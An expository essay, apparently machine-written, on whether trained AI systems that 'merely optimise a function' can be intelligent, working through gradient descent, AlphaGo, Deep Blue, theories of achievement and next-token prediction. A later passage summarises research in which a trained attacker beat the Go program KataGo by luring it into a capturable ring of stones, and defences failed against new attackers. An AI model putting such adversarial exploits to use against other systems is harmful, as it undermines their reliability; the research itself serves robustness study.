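# The objection that trained systems only optimise a function, and the reply that organisms are optimised too

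## What the objection says and the terms it uses

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems in use today come from machine learning. Engineers set up a program with adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than writing out the rules it follows. They also choose an objective function, which measures how well or badly the program does. This can be a score or reward to raise, or a prediction error to lower. During training, a computer repeatedly changes the parameters to improve this measure. Trained systems play board games, translate between languages and write computer code, and many people call them intelligent.

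Critics answer that the word does not fit, because a trained system merely optimises a function. As an argument, the objection runs:

1. The system merely optimises a function.
2. Whatever merely optimises a function is not intelligent.
3. So the system is not intelligent.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the dispute is about the premises. Both premises contain the words "function" and "merely", which critics use in more than one way.

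Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the 2011 Turing Award largely for his work on reasoning with probabilities, put the objection briefly in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018): "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting." Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Pearl's reason is that these systems find associations in data, such as the one between fever and malaria. Associations alone are not enough to work out what would happen if a government banned cigarettes, or how a person's life would have gone if they had finished high school. Pearl added that he was still very impressed, because he had not expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems.

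Pearl was speaking about the systems of 2018, but critics still make the same complaint about newer ones. In a companion remark, reported in Axios' *AI pioneer proposes new roadmap to intelligent machines*, he granted that deep learning has impressive abilities but denied that it is intelligent. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *QOTD*, a column on the technology site TechRadar, applied the remark to large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. Joseph Osborn, a computer scientist interviewed in Pomona College's *What Exactly Is AI?* (2026), tells his students that computer scientists are very unlikely to stumble onto a new kind of mind "using linear algebra". He describes language models as mathematical models built to predict the next most likely word. He also warns against arguing that humans make language because they are intelligent, language models make language, and therefore language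 models are intelligent. He is right that the conclusion does not follow, but the failure of this argument is not evidence that language models lack intelligence, and the critic still has to defend the two premises.

### A worked example of training

Take the two points (1, 2) and (2, 4), and a program with a single parameter, w, that answers y = wx for every input x. Let the objective function be the mean squared error: for each point, take the gap between the program's answer and the right one, square it, and average the squares. This gives

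L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²] = 2.5(w − 2)².

Lower is better, so engineers call this quantity the loss. Its slope, or gradient, is 5w − 10. Where the gradient is negative, a larger w means a smaller loss. Gradient descent is the procedure that repeatedly moves w a little way against the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the rule is

new w = w − 0.1 × (5w − 10).

Start at w = 0. The gradient there is −10, so the rule moves w up by 1. Three steps give these values:

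| Step | w | Gradient | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | −5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 1.75 | −1.25 | 0.156 |

Each step halves the distance between w and 2, which cuts the loss to a quarter of its previous value. The program gets closer to doubling its input with each step, although nobody wrote that rule into it. After three steps, its output for x = 3, which was not among the training points, is 5.25, where exact doubling would give 6.

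Language models start out in much the same way, but with far more parameters. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, say between ten billion and a trillion. The parameters begin at random values, so the first predictions are no better than chance. At each step the procedure adjusts them to narrow the gap between the model's prediction and the word, or piece of a word, that comes next in the training text. After billions of steps the predictions are very good. Developers of chatbots then often train the model further on a different objective function, a score that stands in for the preferences of human raters. "The function" that a chatbot supposedly optimises may therefore be two functions, one after the other.

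Training also usually fails to reach the best possible value. In the example, the loss approaches zero but never reaches it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that trained models in general fail to satisfy their objective function because of three kinds of error, which the example can illustrate. Stopping at w = 1.75 leaves an optimisation error. If the points lay on a curve, no straight line could match them, and that would be an approximation error. Two points are also a small sample from which to infer a rule, so there may be an estimation error even if the line passes through both. These errors limit the premise that the system optimises a function, but they do little to weaken the objection, because the critic can say instead that the system is merely the result of an attempt to optimise one.

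### Two meanings of "function"

In mathematics, a function is a rule that assigns an output to every input. The fitted line y = 1.75x is a function that maps x to y. The loss is a different function, which takes a value of w and returns a measure of error. *Optimisation Is Not What You Need* (Ibias, 2025), a recent technical statement of the objection, uses both kinds of function. It defines a solution to a problem as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an optimisation method as a process that builds such a mapping so as to minimise an objective function.

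"It only computes a function" and "it only came from optimising a function" are therefore separate complaints. Nearly everything with inputs and outputs computes a mapping. A thermostat does, and so does a person, if one lists every history of sights and sounds with the action that follows it. If computing a mapping ruled out intelligence, nothing would be intelligent. The complaint about optimisation applies to far fewer things. It covers the fitted line and a language model, but not a chess program with hand-written rules, which also computes a mapping. A critic who switches between the two complaints without saying so can make one seem obviously true because the other is.

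"Optimises" is also ambiguous. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what designers optimise a thing to do from what the thing itself optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does no searching. Likewise, gradient descent lowered the loss in the example, while the finished line only multiplies. This difference matters a good deal for language models.

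### What "merely" adds

Without the word "merely", the second premise would be that anything that optimises a function is not intelligent. Few people would accept that. A driver who works out the shortest way home is minimising distance, and nobody thinks she is less intelligent for it.

Restoring the word "merely" makes the premise sound much more plausible, because it then covers only things that optimise a function and do nothing else that might count as intelligent. The problem is now the other premise, that a trained system merely optimises. To know that, one must already know that nothing in the system deserves to be called intelligent, which is the point in dispute.

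Millière and Buckner call the underlying mistake the Redescription Fallacy. A critic describes a system in low-level terms, such as statistical calculations, linear algebra or next-word prediction, and concludes that it cannot have some mental capacity. The same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and that a brain cannot think because it is a collection of firing neurons. The inference needs further evidence that a system fitting the description cannot have the capacity. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, similarly objects to the word "just". He grants that engineers train language models on next-word prediction and judge them by it. But he argues that a model that produced just any next word would satisfy no user, and that prediction alone gives no clear way to answer simple questions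 about why a model produces the words it does.

The charge of fallacy shows that the critic has left out a step, but not that the step can't be supplied. For example, "it just does arithmetic" is a good reason to think that a pocket calculator is not intelligent. Whether the objection succeeds depends largely on what step the critic supplies and on what "intelligent" means.

### Two definitions of intelligence

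Osborn tells his students that building an artificial intelligence would require a definition of intelligence that a computer can measure, and he finds that deeply problematic. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two computer scientists, offered such a definition in 2007. On their account intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is a weighted sum:

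Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward stays within a fixed limit.

The formula does not refer to how the agent gets its reward or where the agent came from, and reward is itself an objective function. On the Legg and Hutter definition, then, a system that optimises well in enough environments is intelligent even if it only optimises, which contradicts the premise that mere optimisers are not intelligent. The fitted line still scores low, because multiplying by 1.75 is useful in very few environments.

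Under the rival definition, whether a system is intelligent depends on the nature and complexity of the internal processing that produces its behaviour, as well as on the behaviour itself. Philosophers call this view psychologism, and Millière and Buckner trace it to a 1981 argument by the philosopher Ned Block. For example, a student who copies out the answer key gets full marks, but those marks are poor evidence of intelligence.

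Under this definition, the critic's second premise could be true if optimisation doesn't produce the right kind of inner processing. The definition's weakness is the phrase "the right kind", which writers define differently. Pearl requires a machine to have a model of reality that includes causes. Ibias requires it to represent the possible answers, weigh them, and be able to say that it does not know. Neither definition mentions consciousness, and one can apply either without settling whether the system feels anything.

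### Four versions of the objection

Critics who speak of mere optimisation have at least four different complaints in mind.

The **objection from origin** is that a system produced by optimisation is therefore not intelligent. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a defence of the idea that language models might have mental states, calls arguments of this family the "Etiological Strategy" (an etiology is a causal history) and separates two forms. The first is that the training history already explains the behaviour, so talk of a mind is superfluous. This works only if the mechanical and mental explanations cannot both be true, and if the mechanical one is informative enough on its own. The second is that the training history rules out the mental capacity. A critic making this argument has to say which history the capacity requires and produce evidence that the system lacks it, and both points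 are open to dispute.

Ibias tries to supply the missing step. He argues that optimisation leaves a permanent defect in whatever it produces, called catastrophic forgetting, in which a system that learns a new task abruptly loses an old one. He offers a proof that every method based on adjustable weights must suffer from it when trained on a new problem. The proof falsely assumes that any change in the weights changes the answer to every input. For example, if a program with two parameters answers y = ax₁ + bx₂, training it on the input (1, 0) changes only a. Training it next on (0, 1) changes only b, so its answer to (1, 0) stays the same. Catastrophic forgetting is a well-documented weakness of neural networks, but Ibias has not shown that it is inevitable. He also tested an alternative, a program built on a method he helped to develop, which learned two small medical datasets in turn and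 kept its accuracy of 95.32% on the first. The experiment was limited, as he acknowledges. Even if his proof were sound, the objection would rest on forgetting rather than on the system's origin, so it would not apply to a system that did not forget.

The **objection from mechanism** is that the finished system only turns inputs into outputs by calculation. Osborn's remark about linear algebra is an example. A critic can argue generally that no calculation could ever amount to intelligence, or specifically that these calculations lack some named ingredient. The general version needs an argument that every kind of calculation falls short. Osborn's reason is that human learning and thinking work in different and much more mysterious ways. That may be true, but it shows only that humans and these systems differ. He would also have to argue that only the human way produces intelligence.

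Pearl's complaint is of the specific form. He claims that fitted systems learn only associations, and researchers can investigate whether this is true of a given system. He does not object to machines that calculate, and he expects causal reasoning to lead to machines with human-level intelligence and even robots with free will. His complaint therefore does not support the view that no machine could think.

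The **objection from goals** is that a trained system's only goal is a score that others chose. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) argues that organisms set and pursue their own goals from the outset, while designers supply artificial systems with theirs. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) similarly argues that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and are therefore tools, but it concludes that they lack agency, the capacity to act on intentions of one's own. To conclude that they also lack intelligence, a critic must add that nothing can be intelligent without goals of its own. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists the claim that general intelligence requires such goals among the most contested in the field. The critic must also show that the score is the system's goal, and not only a measure that engineers used in training.

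The distinction between given and chosen goals is less sharp than it looks. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, describes an artificial agent that selects its own goals. It gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal it has selected and 0 otherwise, and it favours goals at which it expects to do better than it has predicted so far. Once it has mastered a goal, its predictions are accurate, so it no longer expects to beat them and turns to another goal. The agent chooses its goals, but an engineer wrote the rule it uses to choose them. Gershman also points out that modellers can draw the boundary between agent and environment in different places. The mathematics allows them to treat hunger as part of the animal or as part of its surroundings. Critics who object that a system's goals come from outside it therefore need to say where they draw that boundary.

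The last objection is the **objection from narrowness**, which says that optimising a system for one task shows skill at that task and not intelligence. It is the most modest of the four, because anyone who makes it can accept that a trained system could be intelligent if it were broad enough. It also fits the Legg and Hutter definition, which measures intelligence by success across many environments. Gershman notes the common view that an agent with one or a few goals may do perfectly well in its niche, while general intelligence requires broad coverage of possible goals. François Chollet, an AI researcher, looks instead at how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A critic who makes this objection has to show that breadth is necessary for intelligence of any kind, and that the particular system lacks it. The second point has to be tested, and the answer can differ between systems. A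 system with one objective function may still perform many tasks. The fitted line has only one use, but a model trained to predict the next word can translate, summarise and write code.

### The two common replies

The achievement reply is that succeeding at a very hard optimisation is an achievement, whatever the method. On this view, a system that solves a problem that every earlier machine failed to solve deserves credit, even if it did so entirely by calculation.

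The other reply draws on biology. An organism's fitness is its expected reproductive success, and inclusive fitness also counts its effects on the reproduction of its relatives. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution, to a first approximation, as a process that selects organisms for inclusive fitness. They offer this as an analogy, and biologists dispute whether selection optimises anything. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) makes the same comparison, in which evolution "optimized" humans for leaving more offspring, but humans act on objectives such as pleasure, love and curiosity.

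The parity reply is that organisms, including humans, are also products of optimisation. If that origin ruled out intelligence in a machine, it would rule it out in people too.

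## AlphaGo and whether success at a hard optimisation is an achievement

The usual example supporting the achievement reply is AlphaGo, a program DeepMind built to play Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and can capture a group of the opponent's stones by completely enclosing it. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

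The rules of Go are short, but no computer can work through all the possible games. Each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, which gives 3^361, or about 10^172, arrangements of the board, roughly 1% of them legal. There are even more possible games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo, gives figures of about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game, which makes roughly 250^150, or 10^360, sequences of moves. The same calculation for chess, with 35 moves per turn and 80 turns, gives about 10^123.

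### How AlphaGo chose its moves

In principle, every Go position has a value, which is the result of the game if both sides play perfectly from there. Finding that value exactly would mean following every line of play to its end. AlphaGo estimated it instead, with the help of two neural networks. The policy network gave a probability for every legal move in a position, so the program could concentrate on a few promising ones. The value network estimated who would win from a position, expressed as a single number, so the program did not have to follow each line to the end.

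DeepMind's researchers trained these networks in stages, each with its own objective function. They began with 30 million positions from an internet Go server and adjusted the policy network to give a higher probability to the move the human expert had made. On positions outside its training data, the network predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result.

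A copy of the policy network then played against earlier versions of itself. It received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training increased its expected reward. The trained copy beat the original network in more than 80% of their games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

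Lastly, the researchers trained the value network to predict the winner by reducing the squared error between its prediction and the result. They first used complete games between humans, and the network memorised their outcomes. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on others. They then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the self-play network had played against itself. The error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so little of the network's accuracy now came from memorising particular games.

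During a match AlphaGo combined the networks with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. The program moves down the tree by choosing, at each point, the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through that move, P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. When the program reaches a new position, it evaluates it with the value network and also plays the game out to the end with a cruder policy that takes two millionths of a second per move. It averages the two results into one evaluation, updates Q and N along the path, and starts again from the top. When the search is over, AlphaGo plays the move that it has tried most often.

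Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bonus u is exactly P / (1 + N). One move has a probability of 0.60, and the search has tried it 59 times with an average evaluation of 0.50. Another has a probability of 0.04, and the search has tried it 3 times with an average of 0.53. The bonus is 0.01 for both, so the search tries the second move next because its average evaluation is higher, although the policy network gave it a fifteenth of the first move's probability. The habits of human experts determine where the search goes first, but a move's bonus shrinks with every visit, so the evaluations count for more and more.

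Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil. No program had beaten a professional at the full-sized game before, and people had thought this was at least a decade away. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* calls it an impressive achievement, but argues that it seems slightly less sudden given the earlier history of computer Go.

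### Move 37

AlphaGo's most famous move was move 37 of the second game against Lee, counting the moves of both players. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, at a stage when experts usually prefer the third or fourth. According to the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at DePauw University, the move baffled both the commentators and Lee, and AlphaGo had estimated that a human would play it about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo went on to win the game.

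The search procedure explains how this could happen. The estimate of one in 10,000 was the kind that a network trained on human moves produces, and it counted against the move. The evaluations of the positions that followed favoured the move and outweighed that estimate. David Silver, who led the project, said that AlphaGo had discovered the move for itself through "introspection and analysis". "Introspection" overstates what comparing evaluations involves, but he was right that nobody had supplied the move.

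Move 37 counts against the suspicion that AlphaGo only repeated what experts had done. AlphaGo also differs from a student who gets full marks by copying, because nobody knows the best move in such a position and so nobody could have given the program an answer key. People remember the move because it was strange and AlphaGo won, but a bad program would also play strange moves, so AlphaGo's long record of wins is better evidence of skill than any one move.

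### Deep Blue and the charge of brute force

A different sort of program had caused the same argument in May 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. It examined some 200 million move sequences per second and judged them largely by rules that experts had written. The objection from origin hardly applies to Deep Blue, because training did little to produce it. Critics instead used the objection from mechanism and said that it won by brute force.

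Critics had made the same complaint a year earlier, when Kasparov lost the opening game of a previous match against Deep Blue but came back to win. In The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, the philosopher John Searle called chess mathematically trivial because every position has an optimal move. He thought a machine that plays chess better than people do was no more important than a pocket calculator that adds better than they do. But the existence of an optimal move does not make it easy to find. Go has optimal moves too, and the difficulty for AlphaGo's designers was finding good moves without being able to compute the best ones. Searle also complained that the computer does not worry about its next move, but that objection concerns consciousness and goals rather than skill.

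Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate who had worked on chess programs since the 1950s, disagreed. He pointed out that Deep Blue's evaluation system let it discard useless moves instead of trying every possible one, and he regarded this selectivity as a form of thinking. "Brute force" was thus an incomplete description even of Deep Blue, and it fits AlphaGo less well, since AlphaGo's networks did much more of the selecting.

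After Deep Blue's 1997 match, the computer scientist Drew McDermott replied in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) to critics who said that the machine only searched blindly. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence would have to break it down into smaller pieces of behaviour that are not themselves intelligent. Each neuron in a brain carries out tiny operations that show no intelligence. The computations of a truly intelligent computer would look just as blind as Deep Blue's, so the blindness of the individual steps is not evidence that the whole system lacks intelligence.

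McDermott also asked people who were sure that grandmasters do not examine 200 million sequences per second, "How do you know?" They usually answered that grandmasters are not aware of doing so, but people are unaware of most of what goes on in their minds. Perhaps a grandmaster's skill comes largely from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions she has studied. The right one occurs to her, and onlookers call this insight. If a computer made the same comparisons, anyone could read the list and would call the process mechanical. McDermott agreed that grandmasters probably don't search as Deep Blue does, but he argued that introspection can't establish this, and that whatever they do instead would look equally blind if a computer did it.

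His best-known line compares people who deny that Deep Blue really thinks about chess with someone who denies that airplanes really fly, on the grounds that their wings don't flap. Douglas Hofstadter, a computer scientist who had written about chess and the mind, had used the same comparison in the 1996 article to reach the opposite conclusion. He had once believed that chess required thought, but Deep Blue persuaded him that a player can bypass deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings.

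McDermott and Hofstadter agree about airplanes and about Deep Blue's method, but they differ over which part of the comparison corresponds to thinking. McDermott treats thinking as like flying, a result that different methods can produce, while Hofstadter treats it as like flapping, which is one of several methods. The comparison cannot settle their disagreement, because each has already chosen what "thinking" refers to. This is the same choice as whether to define intelligence by success or by inner processing.

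Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster quoted in the same article, wondered what the next "arbitrary measure" would be and suggested a computer that plays Go. When that computer arrived, the dispute continued much as before, because people had agreed on the test but not on what passing it would prove. Those who call the success an achievement try to avoid this problem by claiming something more modest than intelligence, but they still need to explain what an achievement is.

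### Bradford's account and Kieval's case for AlphaGo

In *Featured Philosop-her*, a short statement of the theory in her 2015 book *Achievement*, the philosopher Gwen Bradford first observes that an achievement is a process that ends in a product. More is required, since an acorn's growth into an oak is also such a process but is not an achievement. The product need not be valuable. The first ascent of Everest was a great achievement, though standing on top of a mountain is worth nothing in itself.

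Bradford adds two conditions. The process must be difficult, which is why climbing Everest is an achievement and taking a helicopter to the summit hardly is. Difficulty varies from person to person, so tying shoelaces can be an achievement for a man with one arm. The process must also be competent, because someone who is hopelessly confused about what they are doing achieves nothing, however hard they work. Competence does not exclude luck altogether, and Bradford counts the development of penicillin as an achievement although chance played a large part in it.

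In *Artificial achievements*, Kieval (2023) argues that AlphaGo's victory over Lee has all the essential features of an achievement on Bradford's list. He argues that machine learning systems now often accomplish tasks by novel and insightful processes that even their designers cannot follow, and concludes that the achievements are directly attributable to the systems. Bradford holds that achievements are valuable because they exercise the characteristically human capacities of will and reason. Kieval infers that if a machine can achieve things without those capacities, some achievements may have no value.

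We can easily grant that AlphaGo's games were processes that ended in a product, a won match, but difficulty and competence are harder to establish.

### Whether anything is difficult for a machine

According to *Review of Gwen Bradford* (von Kriegstein 2016), Bradford holds that an activity is difficult for someone if it demands enough intense effort from that person. In her view, complexity matters only because complex activities usually take effort. Talking in one's native language is not at all difficult, though it is very complex, and holding a heavy rock overhead is difficult without being complex at all. Bradford doesn't define effort, but *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (Dunkle 2019) takes it to be the strain that people feel when they exert themselves. On that reading, AlphaGo could find Go difficult only if it felt strain, and nothing in its design or play gives reason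 to think that it did.

Karlan (2023), in *Human achievement and artificial intelligence*, doubts that AlphaGo achieved anything. He argues that learning Go was not difficult for it in any obvious sense, and that playing at a high level isn't either. Such a program can play millions of games in the time a human needs for tens or hundreds.

Counting computation as effort is a poor way to rescue Kieval's case, because it would make an inefficient method a greater achievement than an efficient one. AlphaGo did use a lot of computation. One version in DeepMind's paper, spread over many machines, ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. But Silver and colleagues found that playing out many games with the self-play network took 15,000 times more computation than a single use of the value network, and was only slightly more accurate.

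That result would be absurd, but Bradford's theory has similar trouble with human beings. Dunkle objects that a violinist who has practised for decades may play a very difficult piece with little strain, and on Bradford's view the performance then has no great value as an achievement. On the same view, a writer could make an essay more of an achievement by injecting herself with the substance that makes chilli peppers hot before starting. Von Kriegstein similarly objects that, measured by effort alone, the swimmer Michael Phelps's Olympic gold would be no more of an achievement than a slow mile is for a child. These cases suggest that felt effort is the wrong measure, and that the machine's lack of it may matter less than Karlan supposes.

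Dunkle measures difficulty by comparison with others. A task is difficult, and completing it is a valuable achievement, if the average competitor would need unusual effort to do it. The violinist's performance then counts as a valuable achievement, since most violinists would struggle with it. AlphaGo's win apparently counts too, since nearly every human who has tried to beat Lee Sedol has worked extremely hard and still failed.

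Dunkle compares an agent with others who engage in similar activities, but it is unclear whom to compare AlphaGo with. Its task was very difficult if we compare it with human players, but if we compare it with other Go programs, none of which exerts effort, there is no effort to measure. Dunkle's theory may also not apply to AlphaGo, because he wants to explain how achievements make the achiever's life go better, and it is doubtful that AlphaGo has a life that can go better or worse.

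Another option is to measure difficulty without effort. In later work, which Dunkle discusses, von Kriegstein supplements effort with a second measure, the probability of success, by which a task is difficult if an attempt is unlikely to succeed. This measure suits a machine much better, because we can find that most players and programs lose to Lee Sedol without knowing what it is like to be AlphaGo.

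Karlan's comparison with a fighter jet counts against any purely external measure. The jet can outpace the sprinter Usain Bolt, but nobody regards this as an athletic achievement by the jet. The comparison works well against the idea that beating humans is enough, but it describes AlphaGo less well. A jet covers the distance without running, whereas AlphaGo had to do what Lee did and choose one legal move after another on the same board. Still, a calculator has to get the same sums right as a schoolchild, and few people speak of its achievements. On an external measure, the achievement reply can show that the task was hard, but not that it was hard for AlphaGo.

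Karlan is interested in how AlphaGo affected human achievement. When Lee retired in 2019, he said that even if he became number one there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Karlan replies that being the best has little value of its own. If the universe contained only five untalented Go players, being the best of them would be worth almost nothing. Most of the value lies in the play, which a stronger machine doesn't change. He accepts that a little value is lost, but he worries more that AI will crowd people out of some fields, including scientific discovery, and widen the gap between those who have the resources to achieve great things and those who don't.

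### Whether AlphaGo was competent

In Bradford's theory, someone causes a result competently if they have enough justified true beliefs about how their actions bring it about. Karlan finds it implausible that AlphaGo has such beliefs or acts for reasons. *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017), a Responsible Intelligent Systems blog post about a later version that learned the game in three days of self-play, adds that the machine cannot communicate its knowledge. People can access that knowledge only by playing against the machine.

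This is too strong for the 2016 program. DeepMind's paper shows AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning after each candidate move in a game against Fan Hui, and the line of play it expected. Fan played a different reply, but said afterwards that he preferred the one AlphaGo had predicted. The program could not give a reason in words, such as that a group of stones was weak. McDermott's remarks on grandmasters apply here. A strong player often cannot say why a move occurred to her, and people do not call her incompetent for it.

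The belief condition is in any case a poor test of competence in humans. *Succeeding Competently* (von Kriegstein 2019) takes up Bradford's example of Rudy, a good driver who thinks that his car runs on AA batteries. Learning how the engine works would not make him a better driver. His friend Ben knows everything about cars and the rules of the road, but he has never sat in a car and cannot drive competently. Having all the relevant beliefs is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for competence.

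Von Kriegstein proposes instead that an agent reaches a goal competently only if her actions make success likely and she takes them for that reason. AlphaGo clearly meets the first half of this condition. It also chooses moves because of its evaluations, and different evaluations would have led to different moves. That is enough to meet the second half if acting for a reason only means that the choice depends in this way on what makes success likely, but probably not if it also requires an agent who understands and cares about the goal. Von Kriegstein wrote the condition with human agents in mind, and it can be read either way.

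Experiments on other Go programs give more direct evidence about competence. In a 2023 paper, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, a freely available Go program that is stronger than any human and learned mainly by self-play. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring while KataGo failed to defend it. Human experts could learn the trick and use it without a computer's help. An expert in KataGo's position would have seen the danger to the ring. In a 2024 follow-up, Tom Tseng and colleagues tried several ways of making such programs more robust. Some stopped the known attacks, but none stopped newly trained attackers.

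These experiments did not test AlphaGo, so they show only that systems of its general kind can have such a weakness. KataGo can still play Go well despite the weakness, since it beats the best humans in ordinary games. But a human who played at its level would almost certainly notice that the opponent was about to capture a huge group. KataGo's skill must therefore rest partly on something other than the understanding that a human of that strength would have. Its wins against normal opponents could not have revealed this difference, which makes it much less safe to infer understanding from winning.

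### Whether the credit belongs to the engineers

Critics can accept that the match was an achievement and give the credit to DeepMind. Searle said something similar about Deep Blue, which he called a hunk of junk that somebody had designed. AlphaGo's designers chose the networks, the search procedure and the rewards. They also relied on the human players who made the 30 million moves in the training data. Those moves still mattered in the finished program, where the search worked better with the policy network trained on them than with the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues presume this is because humans consider a more varied set of promising moves.

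Kieval answers that the designers could not follow how the system succeeded. This is relevant but does not settle whether the success was an achievement. Someone who rolls a die cannot predict the result either, and rolling a six is not an achievement of the die. AlphaGo differs from the die because it succeeded regularly, and because the features of its networks and search explain why it chose winning moves so often.

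The engineers' work explains why a program so good at Go existed. It does not explain why the program played move 37 in the second game rather than a more ordinary move, since none of the engineers could have chosen moves well enough to beat Lee. Explaining that choice requires looking at how AlphaGo evaluated the position. Similarly, a teacher may deserve great credit for a pupil's education without having played the pupil's games. However, a pupil can also take responsibility for her work and AlphaGo cannot, so any praise that goes beyond recognising the program's skill belongs to the engineers.

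### From skill to intelligence

Even if every doubt about AlphaGo's achievement were answered, the achievement reply would not yet meet the original objection. A critic could agree that AlphaGo achieved something remarkable and still deny that it is intelligent, because achievement and intelligence don't always go together. Holding a heavy rock overhead for several minutes can be an achievement by Bradford's standard, but it takes no great intelligence. Having an easy conversation in one's own language is not an achievement, even though it takes a good deal of intelligence.

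AlphaGo's success bears on intelligence because of the skill behind it. The system chose good moves in positions that nobody had seen before, in a game too large to search exhaustively and with no list of correct moves to copy. This makes it hard to maintain that a system produced by optimisation can only repeat its training data. Whether AlphaGo felt any effort is irrelevant here, and so is who deserves praise. The reply is easier to defend and more relevant when it is stated in terms of skill.

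Critics who object to AlphaGo's narrowness can accept all this and still question how much a single skill shows. McDermott was impatient with talk of blind search, but he still thought Deep Blue was at most "a little bit" intelligent. It could win a chess game but could not recognise or pick up a chess piece, or discuss the game it had just won. He considered breadth close to the essence of intelligence. AlphaGo was narrow in the same way. Its networks took a 19 × 19 board as input, so playing even on the smaller boards that beginners use would have required changes to the program. A program that can only play Go also scores very low under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence.

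François Chollet gave the objection a more precise form in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He distinguishes skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and defines intelligence as that efficiency. His reason is that developers can raise a system's performance on a chosen task almost as far as they like by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data, and the final performance does not show how much of either they used. A fair measure has to account for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience.

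AlphaGo's value network learned from 30 million games. A person who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000, so AlphaGo needed more than 270 times as many, in addition to the human games it started with. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people already know a lot about space, opponents and planning when they start learning Go. Chollet's measure accounts for this knowledge in principle, though nobody knows how to quantify it. Still, the gap is so large that AlphaGo's strength at Go is poor evidence of efficient learning.

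Chollet also based a test on this principle, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples, so practice on one is of limited use for the next. AlphaGo could not attempt them, because it can only output moves on a Go board.

A defender of AlphaGo could reply to Chollet that the learning procedure may be a better thing to judge than the finished program. DeepMind later used a more general version of the method to master chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, starting each time from little more than the rules. The procedure could therefore learn more games than any one player it produced could play. But each game still needed its own training run and millions of practice games, so the reply shows that the method had some breadth but does little to show that it learned efficiently.

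AlphaGo may lack more than breadth. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (Lyre, 2019) maps AI systems along three dimensions: generalisation, grounding (the connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for), and what Lyre calls self-x properties, such as the ability to learn by oneself. AlphaGo does fairly well on self-x properties because it learns through self-play, but it generalises badly beyond Go, and its grounding is at best confined to the board. Someone who defines intelligence by inner processing could also require the right kind of processing, and could cite KataGo's loss of ring-shaped groups as a sign that this is missing.

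None of these additions rules out optimisation. Training on an objective function could in principle produce a system that learns efficiently across many tasks, connects its symbols with the world and notices when the opponent is enclosing a ring of its stones. AlphaGo cannot show whether training ever would, because it was trained only on Go.

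## Language models trained to predict the next word

The objection from narrowness is harder to use against language models than against AlphaGo. Developers first train them on one task, predicting the next word of a text, but the finished models can do many others. Critics therefore usually object instead that the model is only predicting words, however varied its output looks.

### The next-token objective

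Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Millière and Buckner, GPT-4 receives "metaphysics" as three tokens, "met", "aph" and "ysics". Given a sequence of tokens, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1.

During training, the text itself supplies the right answer. Suppose the text is "The cat is on the mat" and the model has processed everything before "mat". If it gives "mat" a probability of p, its loss on that token is

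loss = −ln p,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With p = 0.2, the loss is 1.61. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters slightly so that "mat" would get a higher probability in that context. At p = 0.5 the loss would be 0.69, and at p = 1 it would be zero. The objective function is the average loss over all the tokens in the training text.

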